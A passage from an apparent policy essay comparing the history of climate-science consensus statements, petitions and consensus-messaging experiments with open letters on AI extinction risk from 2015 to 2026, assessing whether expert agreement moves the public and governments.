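Eighteen American scientific societies signed a letter to Congress in 2009, according to Inside Climate News' *Science Organizations Again Urge Congress to Take Climate Change Seriously*, and 31 signed another in 2016. They wrote that greenhouse gases from human activities are the primary driver of climate change and that emissions must fall substantially. AIP's *Scientific Societies Issue Statement to Congress Reaffirming Climate Science Consensus* (2016) explains that the American Physical Society agreed but did not sign in 2016 because it preferred to use the wording of its own statement.

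Johnson (2015), the society's press secretary, describes the procedure behind that wording. A panel reviews each of the society's statements every five years. For the climate statement, a subcommittee held a workshop with six climate experts, the panel wrote a draft, and the governing board sent it to the members, each of whom could comment once. The council then voted.

Some members of the American Physical Society objected to the word "incontrovertible" in its 2007 statement and petitioned for a replacement that cast doubt on global warming. Newswise's *APS Council Overwhelmingly Rejects Proposal to Replace Society's Current Climate Change Statement* reports that the council rejected the petition after a review by a committee of eminent scientists, though the committee also wanted the statement's clarity and tone reconsidered. During the next revision, Steven Koonin, the physicist who led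 the review, resigned after his colleagues turned down his wording. The 2015 statement was still hedged, but Inside Climate News' *In a New Policy Statement, the Nation’s Physicists Toughen Their Stance* (2021) reports that the 42-member council later voted unanimously to drop the hedges.

The dissenters had several chances to win, and the society recorded each defeat, though a council vote doesn't measure the opinions of 50,000 physicists, many of whom know little about the climate. No major computing society appears to have put the claim about extinction from AI through a similar procedure.

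### Thirty thousand names

The Oregon Petition of 1998 looked similar but was much larger. Arthur Robinson, a biochemist, organised it to persuade the United States to reject the Kyoto Protocol. Its signers declared there was no convincing evidence that human emissions would cause "catastrophic heating" of the atmosphere. Frederick Seitz, the physicist who had accused the IPCC of corrupting peer review, wrote the covering letter. He enclosed an unreviewed article formatted almost exactly like one from the National Academy of Sciences' journal.

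Seitz was a former president of the academy, and its council quickly disowned the petition. The National Academy of Sciences' *Statement of the Council of the NAS Regarding Global Change Petition* (1998) lists all 17 council members and notes that one abstained and another could not take part. Readers can therefore see that 15 of 17 supported the statement, but no one could calculate the equivalent share for the petition.

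Robinson asked signers only for a bachelor's degree or higher in a suitable scientific field. He eventually reported 31,487 names, including 9,029 people with PhDs. Snopes' *Over 30,000 Scientists Declare Climate Change a Hoax* points out that, by his group's own figures, only 12% had degrees in earth, environmental or atmospheric science. Skeptical Science counts 39 climate specialists among the signers. Pranksters added the names of a Spice Girl and characters from the television series *M\*A\*S\*H*. According to DeSmog's *Oregon Petition*, Robinson admitted that with thousands of signatures arriving "there's no way of filtering out a fake".

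In 2001 Scientific American tried to trace 30 signers who claimed PhDs in climate science, and identified 26. Eleven still agreed with the petition, but only one of them was an active climate researcher. Six would no longer sign it, three did not remember it, one had died and five never answered.

Skeptical Science's *The tricks employed by the flawed OISM Petition Project to cast doubt* calculates that 10.6 million Americans had earned suitable degrees since 1970, so even if every name on the petition had been real, the signers would have made up 0.3% of them. In a group that large, a view held by one graduate in a thousand could fill a list of 10,000. The wording also made the petition easier to sign, since a scientist who believed that humans had caused most of the warming could still doubt that it would be catastrophic.

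People still used the total. In April 1998 the Global Climate Coalition's *Climate Watch Brief* (1998), a newsletter from the industry lobby group, led with the news that more than 15,000 scientists wanted the United States to reject Kyoto. The organisers went further and argued that any consensus among American scientists was *against* human-caused warming, in answers to frequent questions that a user copied into the forum thread *Global Warming Petition Project*.

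Defenders of climate science have also collected signatures. In 2010, 255 members of the US National Academy of Sciences signed a letter supporting climate research. According to Skeptical Science, the organisers were in a hurry and asked only a small fraction of members, mostly in the sections closest to the subject. These signers knew far more about the climate than Robinson's did, which makes the letter better evidence, but we can't tell from it what share of the academy would have signed.

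### What AI researchers have signed

The first widely signed letter on AI risk came out of the Future of Life Institute's Puerto Rico conference in January 2015. Its signers recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", which almost any researcher could support. Yann LeCun and Thomas Dietterich, both sceptical of talk about extinction, signed it alongside Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

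Two years later the institute held another conference, at Asilomar in California, and published 23 principles on research, ethics and long-term risks. It kept only principles that at least 90% of the attendees supported. That percentage is a share of a known group, but the institute had chosen the group. On the upper limits of AI, one of the hardest questions, the attendees agreed only that there was "no consensus" and that people should therefore avoid strong assumptions. LeCun signed the principles, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind.

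From 2023 the demands became more specific, and the lists of signers began to differ.

| Statement | What the signers wanted | Who signed | Who was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Bengio, Stuart Russell, Musk and more than 31,000 others | Hinton, LeCun, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
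| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the heads of those three companies | LeCun, Meta's leaders, Musk |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, Beijing, March 2024 | Limits on AI, such as no copying or improving itself without human approval and help | Bengio, Russell, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and other invited scientists | Anyone without an invitation |
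| Singapore Consensus, May 2025 | Research on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release | More than 100 contributors from 11 countries, some from leading companies | Anyone without an invitation |
| Call for red lines, September 2025 | An enforceable international agreement on what AI must never do, by the end of 2026 | More than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates and some company staff | The heads of the leading companies |
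| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and, by late 2026, 134,015 people in all | The heads of the leading American companies |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | American support for tools that could slow automated AI development | 1,171 employees of leading AI companies | People outside those companies |

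The two invitation-only meetings brought together scientists from China and the West, who have few other places to agree on a text. The Singapore participants wrote a research agenda and recommended no regulation. The Beijing participants went further and signed up to limits that today's companies may be approaching. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Whether that would break the 2024 Beijing limit depends on how much of the work humans still do.

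The call for red lines left governments to decide what the lines should be, which helped it attract signers who disagreed about where to draw them. It did set a deadline of the end of 2026, which governments now look certain to miss.

### One sentence against six months

Signers of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) accepted a long list of claims and demands. The letter said AI companies were in an "out-of-control race" and called on all of them to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If they would not, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. It also called for new regulators, watermarks on AI output, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

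Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several campaign groups, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Other signers first saw the letter when the institute asked them to sign. Some then qualified their support in public. The institute replied that not all its signers agreed "a hundred percent" and that this was fine. That is honest, but it makes it hard to know what each signature meant. Somebody had also leaked the letter early, and strangers added false names, including LeCun's.

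Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, tried a single sentence. Its signers wanted "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". A news report that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted explains that the organisers kept the text to 22 words to make it as widely acceptable as possible. This time they confirmed every name by email or personal contact. (Leiden Declaration, a 2026 text on AI in mathematics with 4,443 signatures, has a similar check, using verified emails or the identity numbers that researchers attach to their papers.)

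The one-sentence statement drew signers who had not signed the pause letter, including Hinton, as well as Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, whose companies would have had to pause. It did not commit signers to any particular action. They could disagree about how likely extinction was, and could want new laws or just more research. The Irish Times' *Mitigating risk of ‘extinction’ from AI technology should be ‘global priority’* (2023) remarked that the signers hadn't made clear what they thought might become extinct.

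The Center for AI Safety explains in its *Statement on AI Risk* that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the severe risks seriously, a narrower purpose than measuring opinion. Common knowledge means that people know something, know that others know it, and so on. A researcher who privately worries about extinction may keep quiet if she thinks her colleagues would laugh, and a list of eminent signers gives her reason to think they won't. A list can do this without showing what share of experts agree, and the 2023 one did it well.

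The organisers overstated the result when they described it. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) said that top scientists were warning of a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signers had put extinction from AI on the same list of priorities as nuclear war, but had not compared the size of the two dangers. They could reasonably have made the same complaint that the American academy made about the Royal Society's press release.

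### Asking for more

The superintelligence statement tested how far the 2023 agreement went. Its signers wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, says he personally invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign, and none did. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed the sentence about extinction. Futurism's *Steves Unite* also noted that Musk, who had signed the pause letter, had not signed this statement.

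The more a text would have required of company leaders, the fewer of them signed it. The public did not follow the same pattern. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* has far more signatures than the extinction statement because anyone can add a name online, and its total includes 5,000 from a separate campaign. The comparison among experts is also imperfect, since the organisers approached different people at different times.

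Climate scientists had to show that they agreed before governments would act against emissions. Under the superintelligence statement, the burden of proof would shift to AI companies, which would have to wait for scientists to agree that their product was safe. But the signers named no body to decide when a consensus exists.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports an objection from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly, and said that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". This is a good criticism of short statements in general, because most of the disagreement is about enforcement. In Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's account of the launch, Russell answers that the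 signers propose only to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers think could cause extinction. Ball could accept that and still want to know who would check the safety measures.

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. There were 1,134 signers at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the number has since grown a little. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, although the headline of ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) gave that impression.

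These employees know more about these systems than almost anyone, and they were asking for restraints on their own industry, so their signatures are stronger evidence than most. But Google and Meta alone employ more than 200,000 people, few of whom build the most advanced models. Without knowing how many employees do that work, or how many of them saw the statement, nobody can say whether the signers are a majority or a small minority of the people who build these models.

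Other texts in 2026 had broader support outside the field. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* describes the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which was drawn up at a meeting in New Orleans in January and has signers ranging from a teachers' union to Bannon. That range makes the declaration good evidence of a political coalition but weak evidence of expert agreement. In October, several hundred scientists called for a global oversight body after a series of cyberattacks, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026).

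### What the critics said

LeCun did not object to the general texts of 2015 and 2017. When the extinction statement was published, he replied that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks because it did not exist. He thought it was premature to discuss making such a machine safe until there was a design for one even as clever as a dog. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued for acting early, pointing out that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. Rapid progress since 2023 has strengthened Hendrycks's case, although LeCun objected to the timing of the discussion, not to preparing for disasters in general.

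Researchers who study the harms AI already causes had a different complaint. The pause letter cited a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. All four replied within days that the letter drew attention to imaginary future minds and away from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. The Future of Life Institute answered that the two concerns were "not mutually exclusive" and pointed to its support for rules on present harms.

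Experiments on public opinion can test whether warnings about extinction crowd out other concerns, but researchers do not always divide neatly between the two. The pause letter's drafters also cited Laura Weidinger, whose work covers the ethical and social harms of language models. In 2026 she signed *Pacing the Frontier* and commented that a mindless race without assurances on governance or the public interest was not the way to introduce AI.

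In July 2023, critics of the extinction claim responded with their own letter, circulated by BCS, the British professional body for computing. It called AI a force for good, and more than 1,300 people signed it. Fortune (2023) reports that the signatories rejected a "nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords". In 2015, Scott Alexander had feared this kind of contest between rival lists, and neither list could settle the dispute over extinction risk.

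Other critics suspected the company leaders of signing out of self-interest, and they had some reason to. Altman asked Congress to license powerful AI in May 2023, and *Time* reported the next month that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. Musk had already registered an AI company, xAI, when the pause letter appeared. But the signers who didn't work for an AI company included Bengio, Russell, Hinton (who had just resigned from Google) and Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning. The case for taking the statement seriously therefore didn't depend on the company leaders, though their signatures added publicity.

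### What followed in 2023

No leading company announced a pause in response to the March letter. The letter's effect on politics is easier to trace because some politicians mentioned it. In April, a group of European Parliament members negotiating the AI Act wrote that they shared some of the signers' concerns, though not the more alarmist ones, and called for a global summit. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, referred to the letter when it urged governments to adopt its existing ethical framework for AI. The Future of Life Institute also mentions an advocacy group's complaint about OpenAI, sent to American regulators in the same week as the letter. The group must have started writing the complaint earlier, and its president had signed the letter, so the complaint and the letter probably came from the same concern.

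Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the extinction statement in her annual address that September, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in October, a week before the Bletchley summit. Its short, unspecific wording made it easy to quote as well as to sign.

Showing that either statement caused a policy is much harder. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a week before the date on the pause letter, and ChatGPT had been in the news for months. Sunak had discussed existential threats with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, six days before their signatures became public. The Center for AI Safety's press release cites a poll in which 61% of Americans already believed that AI threatened humanity's future. European officials had proposed the AI Act in 2021. Governments might well have held a summit in 2023 without either statement.

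At Bletchley in November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they did not mention extinction.

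## Whether telling people that experts agree changes their minds

Open letters and expert reports can show that specialists are worried, but premise 4 of the argument from climate also requires the public to change its mind. Psychologists have tested many times whether expert agreement changes minds about climate change, usually by telling people that 97% of climate scientists accept that humans are warming the planet. People who hear the figure raise their estimate of how many scientists agree, often by a lot. They become only slightly more convinced of the warming themselves, and their support for action barely increases.

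### The gateway belief model

In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) proposed a theory of how telling people about scientific consensus changes their minds. Someone reads that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, and raises her estimate of how many do. Few people can judge climate research for themselves, so she takes the experts' agreement as a sign that they are right. She becomes more confident that the climate is changing and that humans are responsible, and she worries more. These beliefs and her worry make her more likely to think people should act. They call her estimate, or perceived consensus, the "gateway" because the message should work only by raising it, so a reader who sees the 97% figure but doesn't raise her estimate should not change her other views.

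Surveys had already found that people who think scientists agree are more likely to accept climate change and to support policies against it. But a survey can't show which belief leads to the other, since people who accept climate change may assume that scientists do too. In an experiment, researchers randomly choose who is told that scientists agree, so any consistent difference between the groups afterwards should come from the message.

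In the 2015 experiment, 1,104 Americans answered questions about climate change on scales from 0 to 100, including what percentage of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. Most then saw one of ten versions of the 97% message, which included plain text, a pie chart and metaphors. A control group read unrelated news about Angelina Jolie's double mastectomy and a new *Star Wars* series. Then everyone answered the same questions again.

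The message raised estimates of the consensus by 12.8 points compared with the control group. To test the rest of the chain, the researchers looked at whether people who changed one answer also changed the next. A 10-point rise in perceived consensus went with a rise of about 1.2 points in belief that climate change is happening and about 1.5 points in belief that humans are causing it. Worry rose too, partly because of those beliefs, and a 10-point rise in worry went with a 1.9-point rise in support for action. Multiplying the effects along each route from the message to support for action, then adding the routes together, gives a rise of about half a point out of 100. The researchers nonetheless described their findings as the "strongest evidence to date" that public understanding of the consensus matters.

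### The argument over the numbers

In 2017 Dan Kahan reanalysed the same data in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*. Kahan, who studies how group loyalties shape beliefs about science, already doubted that consensus messages help much. He found that the published before-and-after averages for belief, worry and support combined people who had seen the message with people who had read about *Star Wars* instead. When he separated the two groups, the message had raised belief that climate change is happening by 2.5 points and support for action by 2.1, differences that could easily be due to chance. It had raised belief in human causation by 3.9 points and worry by 2.8. Those differences are less likely to be due to chance, but they accounted for less than 1% of the variation in people's answers.

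Even the result for human causation was hard to interpret. The question began "Assuming climate change IS happening", so someone who thought climate change was a hoax could give a higher answer without changing her mind.

Kahan also objected to how the researchers had tested the chain. They randomly assigned people to see the message, but they could not randomly assign how much it raised each person's estimate. For the later links, they could only compare participants whose estimates had risen a lot with those whose estimates had risen less. Someone in an agreeable mood might raise all her answers together, and the analysis would then show a causal chain that did not exist.

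Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach replied in the same journal with *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* They argued that a message can work through an intermediate step even if nobody can detect its overall effect, because effects get smaller along the chain. Their control group was also small, with 115 people against 989 who saw a message, so its averages were imprecise. They had checked whether the message influenced later answers by any route other than perceived consensus, and found that it didn't. They also quoted Kahan's defence of his own earlier research on gun control, in which he used a baseball comparison to argue that small effects can matter.

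Van der Linden and his colleagues are right that a missing overall effect doesn't refute the theory. But as Kahan points out, the 2015 data couldn't establish it, because respondents in an agreeable mood would produce the same pattern. Someone deciding whether to pay for a publicity campaign can ignore much of this dispute. She only needs to know how much the message changes people's views in total, and measuring that takes a larger experiment.

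### How the effect shrinks

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The gateway belief model*, repeated the experiment with 6,301 Americans, half of whom saw the message. To hide the experiment's purpose, they also asked participants about drunk driving and the Apple Watch, and told them that the statement they saw was picked at random from a large database of media statements. In fact, everyone outside the control group saw the 97% figure.

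This time the message changed every answer by more than chance could explain. Researchers usually compare such changes using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers. A *d* of 0.5 would put the average person who saw the message above about 69% of the control group, and a *d* of 0.1 above about 54%. The effect was very large for perceived consensus (0.88) and smaller for belief in human causation (0.23), belief that the planet is warming (0.14), worry (0.11) and support for action (0.09).

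That last effect is a difference of 0.08 on a seven-point scale, equivalent to one person in twelve moving up one point and nobody else moving. The control group's answers also show why Kahan was right to insist on separating the groups. Worry rose by 0.28 points among those who saw the message and by 0.18 among those who didn't, so almost two thirds of the increase in the first group had nothing to do with the message.

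Nearly all the early experiments were American. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) recruited 10,527 people on six continents for *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. Van der Linden was a co-author, which makes the modest results more convincing. Before seeing any message, participants put the consensus about 12 points too low on average, and 72% underestimated it. The 97% message had an effect of *d* = 0.47 on perceived consensus, 0.10 on belief in human causation, 0.06 on belief that the climate is changing and 0.02 on support for action. The researchers found weak evidence that it had no direct effect on support for action. Participants were people who were easy to recruit online, and two thirds had degrees, so the figures may not hold for whole populations.

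Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021), in *Using a News Article to Convey Climate Science Consensus Information*, tested consensus information in a form closer to how people come across it. They added two sentences about the scientific consensus near the end of a real news story about climate change making beer more expensive. Of their 1,048 American participants, some read this version, some read the original story, some read only the 97% statement, and the rest answered the questions before reading anything. The added sentences raised perceived consensus about as much as the 97% statement alone did. Neither detectably changed belief in climate change, expectations of being harmed by it, or support for action.

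| Experiments | Perceived consensus | People's own beliefs | Support for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| American replication, 6,301 people | 0.88 | 0.14 (warming is happening), 0.23 (humans cause it) | 0.09 |
| 27 countries, 10,527 people | 0.47 | 0.06 (change is happening), 0.10 (humans cause it) | 0.02 |
| News story and bare statement, 1,048 Americans | 0.23 and 0.32 | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
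| Two earlier meta-analyses | 0.56 | 0.09 to 0.12, including worry | No effect, from one of the two |

The last row comes from Većkalov and colleagues, who summarise two meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many experiments). They used a measure almost identical to Cohen's *d*. The result for support for action covers several kinds of climate message, including consensus messages.

The beer experiment probably doesn't contradict the others, though it appears to. Rode's team had about 260 people in each group, and a study of that size will usually miss an effect of 0.1. Their results are as consistent with the message changing beliefs very slightly as with it not changing them at all.

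Even the large effect on perceived consensus may be partly due to memory, because participants read the number 97 and then give a percentage a few minutes later. In the 2015 data, almost a third of those who had seen the message answered exactly 97. In their reply to Kahan, van der Linden and his co-authors cite an experiment in which an unrelated high number didn't have the same effect, so people were taking in what the message meant. But they could remember the figure without being convinced by it. Rode and colleagues also asked whether a "vast majority" of climate scientists agree, and the message did not significantly change the answers, although most people agreed strongly to begin with.

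Van der Linden's team measured support for action by asking whether people "should be doing more or less to reduce climate change". This measure is weaker than it sounds, because someone can want people to do more and still vote against a fuel tax. In a 2016 experiment that Kahan describes, Deryugina and Shurchkov asked about actual policies. They found that a consensus message made people think human causation more likely but did not raise their support for any policy. The effect on belief had faded six months later.

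Defenders of consensus messages answer that one sentence, read once, could hardly have a larger effect, and that a campaign would repeat it many times from many trusted sources. They may be right, but in the 27 countries the message had the least effect on people who had heard it before, so each repetition may well add less than the one before.

### Politics, skill and bias

Kahan's best-known explanation for public disagreement about climate change is that people pay attention to evidence that suits their group. Van der Linden and his co-authors, who reject this view, take it to imply that hearing that scientists agree could push conservatives and liberals further apart. The early evidence was mixed. In 2013 Lewandowsky, Gignac and Vaughan found that a consensus message made Australians more likely to accept that humans are causing climate change, and cancelled out the influence of free-market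 views. Three years later Cook and Lewandowsky found that such a message made Americans who strongly favoured free markets less convinced. They and a third colleague then repeated the study with a larger American sample and did not find this effect.

Later experiments have mostly found no backfire either. In the 2019 replication, conservatives raised their estimates of the consensus more than liberals did, probably because they started lower, at 62% compared with 76%. But their own beliefs changed no more than liberals' did. Kahan had found the same pattern in the 2015 data. The message raised estimates of the consensus by about 22 points more among Republicans than among Democrats, relative to each party's control group, but it had no significantly larger effect on Republicans' other views. Rode's team suggest that some conservatives accept that scientists agree but still don't believe them.

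Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, investigated why someone might react that way. They asked a representative sample of 2,545 Americans to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are changing the climate. At each level, participants said how likely they thought this was to be true. They also rated the scientists' skill at detecting the truth and their bias, meaning a tendency to take a position whatever the evidence.

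Among the 847 people who received no other information, each extra percentage point of agreement raised belief in human-caused climate change by about a quarter of a point. Higher agreement also led people to rate the scientists as both more skilled and more biased. This makes sense, because a field might agree almost completely if its members are good at finding the truth or if they are all committed to the same conclusion. Unskilled scientists with no shared bias would tend to disagree with each other. Being told that 97% of scientists agree can therefore make some people trust the scientists more and others more suspicious of them.

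Changes in how people saw the scientists, mainly in how skilled they thought the scientists were, accounted for about 45% of the total effect of consensus on belief. The share was 40% and 9% in two further samples, so it is hard to say how important this is in general. But these judgements of scientists were better than age, income, education and politics at predicting who would respond to the messages.

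About a quarter of participants believed less in human-caused climate change at 99% expert agreement than at 50%, and 54% lowered their answers between 97% and 99%. Some may have found near-unanimity suspicious, but random variation probably explains much of that 54%. Two more points of agreement should hardly matter, and people who answer almost the same question twice on a 100-point scale will often give a slightly lower second answer.

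The team also tried adding one of two paragraphs to the consensus figures. One, on the long history of climate science, raised belief in human causation by a further 2.4 points. The other, on how scientific institutions keep bias in check, had a smaller and less certain effect. Neither did much to reduce the bias that people saw.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to copy the method for AI risk. Research on whether advanced AI would stay under human control is much younger than climate science, so it has no comparable history to describe. And when people distrust those who warn of AI catastrophe, they usually suspect them of bias, either from fear or from an interest in selling impressive products, and neither paragraph shifted judgements of bias.

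### What a lower number would do

Climate campaigners can truthfully say that a very high percentage of experts agree, but nobody can truthfully say this about AI experts' views on extinction. The climate experiments provide some evidence about how people would respond to a lower percentage, although few researchers have tested one.

Orchinik estimates that hearing that 75% of scientists agree, instead of 97%, would lower belief by about 5 points out of 100, and hearing 50% would lower it by about 11. A divided field would therefore lose some of its power to persuade, but not most of it. These estimates may be too high because every participant answered at all five levels of agreement and could see that the answers were supposed to vary. Most other experiments show each participant a single message.

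In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, Kerr and Wilson (2018) tested single messages on 696 psychology students in New Zealand. They told some students that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, told others that 63% do, and gave a third group no message. The students' average estimate had been about 79%. The 97% message raised it to 92%, and the 63% message lowered it to 67%. Yet all three groups ended with almost identical beliefs about climate change, averaging 5.47, 5.44 and 5.44 on a seven-point scale. The students mostly accepted climate change already, and the 63% message did not make them doubt it.

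The researchers also gave some students a message about genetically modified food, and it worked better. Students who read that 97% of food scientists consider it safe raised their estimates of the agreement from 57% to 87%, and were more confident in its safety than students who read nothing (4.37 compared with 4.02). People may be easier to persuade when they have thought less about a subject. If so, messages about AI might change more minds than messages about climate change. But the researchers copied the 97% figure from the climate message and acknowledge that it probably isn't the true level of agreement about food, so part of the bigger effect could come from the exaggerated figure.

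A third group read that 63% of food scientists think modified food is safe, and their estimates hardly changed, because they had already guessed 64%. Messages move people's estimates towards the stated number, whether they start above or below it. An accurate figure about AI will therefore raise concern only among people who think experts are less worried than they are. Those who have read headlines about scientists predicting the end of humanity may overestimate how many experts expect it, and an accurate figure would lower their estimate.

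Campaigners can't avoid this by adding a more alarming claim to an accepted one. In the 27-country experiment, some participants read the 97% figure and also that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis. They were no more worried or supportive of action than participants who read only the 97% figure. The researchers suggest that 88% may not be convincing enough, or that people's guesses were already close to it. Most opinions about AI risk have much less than 88% support among AI researchers.

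*The gateway (mis)belief model* (Logemann, Rode and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed two American online experiments with 207 and 755 participants who had seen misinformation about climate change. The misinformation lowered their estimates of the consensus, which in turn lowered their support for action. This is hard to reconcile with Kerr and Wilson's finding that students kept their beliefs when their estimates fell, unless misinformation also gives people reasons for doubt that a bare percentage doesn't.

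*Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* (Myers, Maibach and colleagues, 2015) found that people gave higher estimates of agreement among climate scientists when the message included a number. A message about AI would need a number too, but the best-known one involves a probability. "Half of AI researchers surveyed gave at least a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad" is accurate, but many readers would remember it as "half of AI researchers expect extinction".

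### Consensus messages about AI

Researchers have begun to test the gateway belief model on AI, but with messages meant to build support for AI rather than concern about its risks. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) describes two preregistered experiments in which messages about scientific agreement indirectly increased people's support for AI research and their willingness to raise awareness of it. The messages led people to think that more scientists agreed, which gave them more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope.

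The messages worked more through beliefs among participants who had a low opinion of scientists' ability to work together, and more through hope among those who had a high opinion of it.

These findings show that the first steps of the model can apply to AI, but like the 2015 study Kahan criticized, they found only an indirect effect, which is weaker evidence than an overall change in support. They also concern good news about AI. Hopeful people may support research that benefits them with no obvious downside, whereas acting on a warning would mean accepting rules, delays or higher prices. Worry accounted for most of the effect in van der Linden's climate experiments, and worry about AI may not respond to expert opinion as hope does.

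Both sides of the AI risk debate can use consensus messages. A company could truthfully advertise that most AI researchers think AI is more likely to turn out well than badly, while campaigners quote the share who see a real chance of disaster. Van der Linden and colleagues report that competing claims can cancel out a consensus message on climate. Their remedy is "inoculation", which means warning people in advance about opponents' misleading tactics. This works for the Oregon Petition, because most of its signers had no expertise in climate. Using it against Yann LeCun or the many other AI researchers who doubt that extinction is likely would be dishonest, because they are experts and their disagreement is real.

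In 2018, Seth Baum proposed that researchers first work towards agreement about superintelligence and then publicise that agreement. Later climate experiments support that order, because publicity can only bring people's estimates of expert agreement closer to the actual level. But they also suggest that publicity would raise support for policies very little, if at all.

Baum's main audience, the people who might build superintelligence, may respond differently from the citizens and students in the climate experiments. AI developers know many of the experts personally and can judge their arguments, so agreement among those experts might influence them more than a consensus percentage influences people outside the field. Severin Field's small experiment doesn't settle this, because his participants read arguments and news, not figures on how many of their colleagues agreed.

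Until researchers agree on more, communicators could publicise the narrower claim that nobody can yet show that an AI system much more capable than its overseers would stay under their control. To make this a consensus message, someone would first have to survey a well-defined group of experts and publish the share who accept it.

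## Whether scientific agreement leads governments to act

Telling people that scientists agree does little to increase their support for climate policy, but officials read assessments that most people never see, and they sometimes sign treaties that few voters have asked for. Premise 4 could therefore still hold if scientific agreement influences governments directly. The history of climate policy gives this idea some support, though emissions have risen for most of that time.

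### Three treaties and rising emissions

Governments have concluded three main climate treaties, each about two years after a major IPCC report.

| Treaty | What the IPCC had just concluded | What governments agreed | Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention, 1992 | The warming so far could be largely natural | To avoid dangerous climate change, with rich countries aiming to return to 1990 emissions by 2000 | About 23 billion tonnes |
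| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Humans have a "discernible" influence on climate | Binding cuts for rich countries, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels | About 24 billion tonnes |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Humans are extremely likely to be the main cause of warming | To keep warming well below 2 °C, with each country setting its own target | About 35 billion tonnes |

Emissions passed 37 billion tonnes in 2024, more than 60% above their 1990 level.

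Agreement on the physics and a forecast was enough for governments to adopt the first climate treaty, before the IPCC could say that humans had warmed the planet. The UN General Assembly opened negotiations in December 1990, a few months after the first IPCC report, so the report probably helped bring about the treaty. The case for the IPCC's influence on Kyoto is weaker, because governments had agreed to those talks in Berlin in April 1995, months before the IPCC's Madrid meeting chose the word "discernible" to describe human influence on the climate. But in July 1996 ministers endorsed the IPCC's new report, and the United States announced at the same meeting that it would accept binding targets.

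The IPCC's 2007 report raised the panel's confidence that humans were causing global warming to "very likely". The panel shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize, but governments still failed to agree on binding targets in Copenhagen in 2009 because they could not settle who should cut emissions and who should pay.

American senators had raised the same problem in July 1997, when they voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would bind rich countries without binding developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Many of them accepted the science. The United States later signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it.

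American voters divided by party while the evidence grew stronger. In Gallup's polls of the late 1990s, roughly half of Republicans and half of Democrats said that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about four in ten Republicans and three quarters of Democrats said so. The United States joined the Paris Agreement under Barack Obama, left under Donald Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden and left again under Trump. In January 2026, Trump also ordered the country's withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate convention and the IPCC.

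The IPCC publishes the same reports for every country, so comparing countries helps to separate the effect of the science from other influences. In 2008 British MPs passed a law with binding emissions targets, and only a handful voted against it. The next year the American House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill to cap emissions, but the Senate never voted on it. The two countries differed in their party politics and in the strength of the fossil fuel industry and its campaigns to cast doubt on the science. The United States also has a Senate in which a minority can block a bill.

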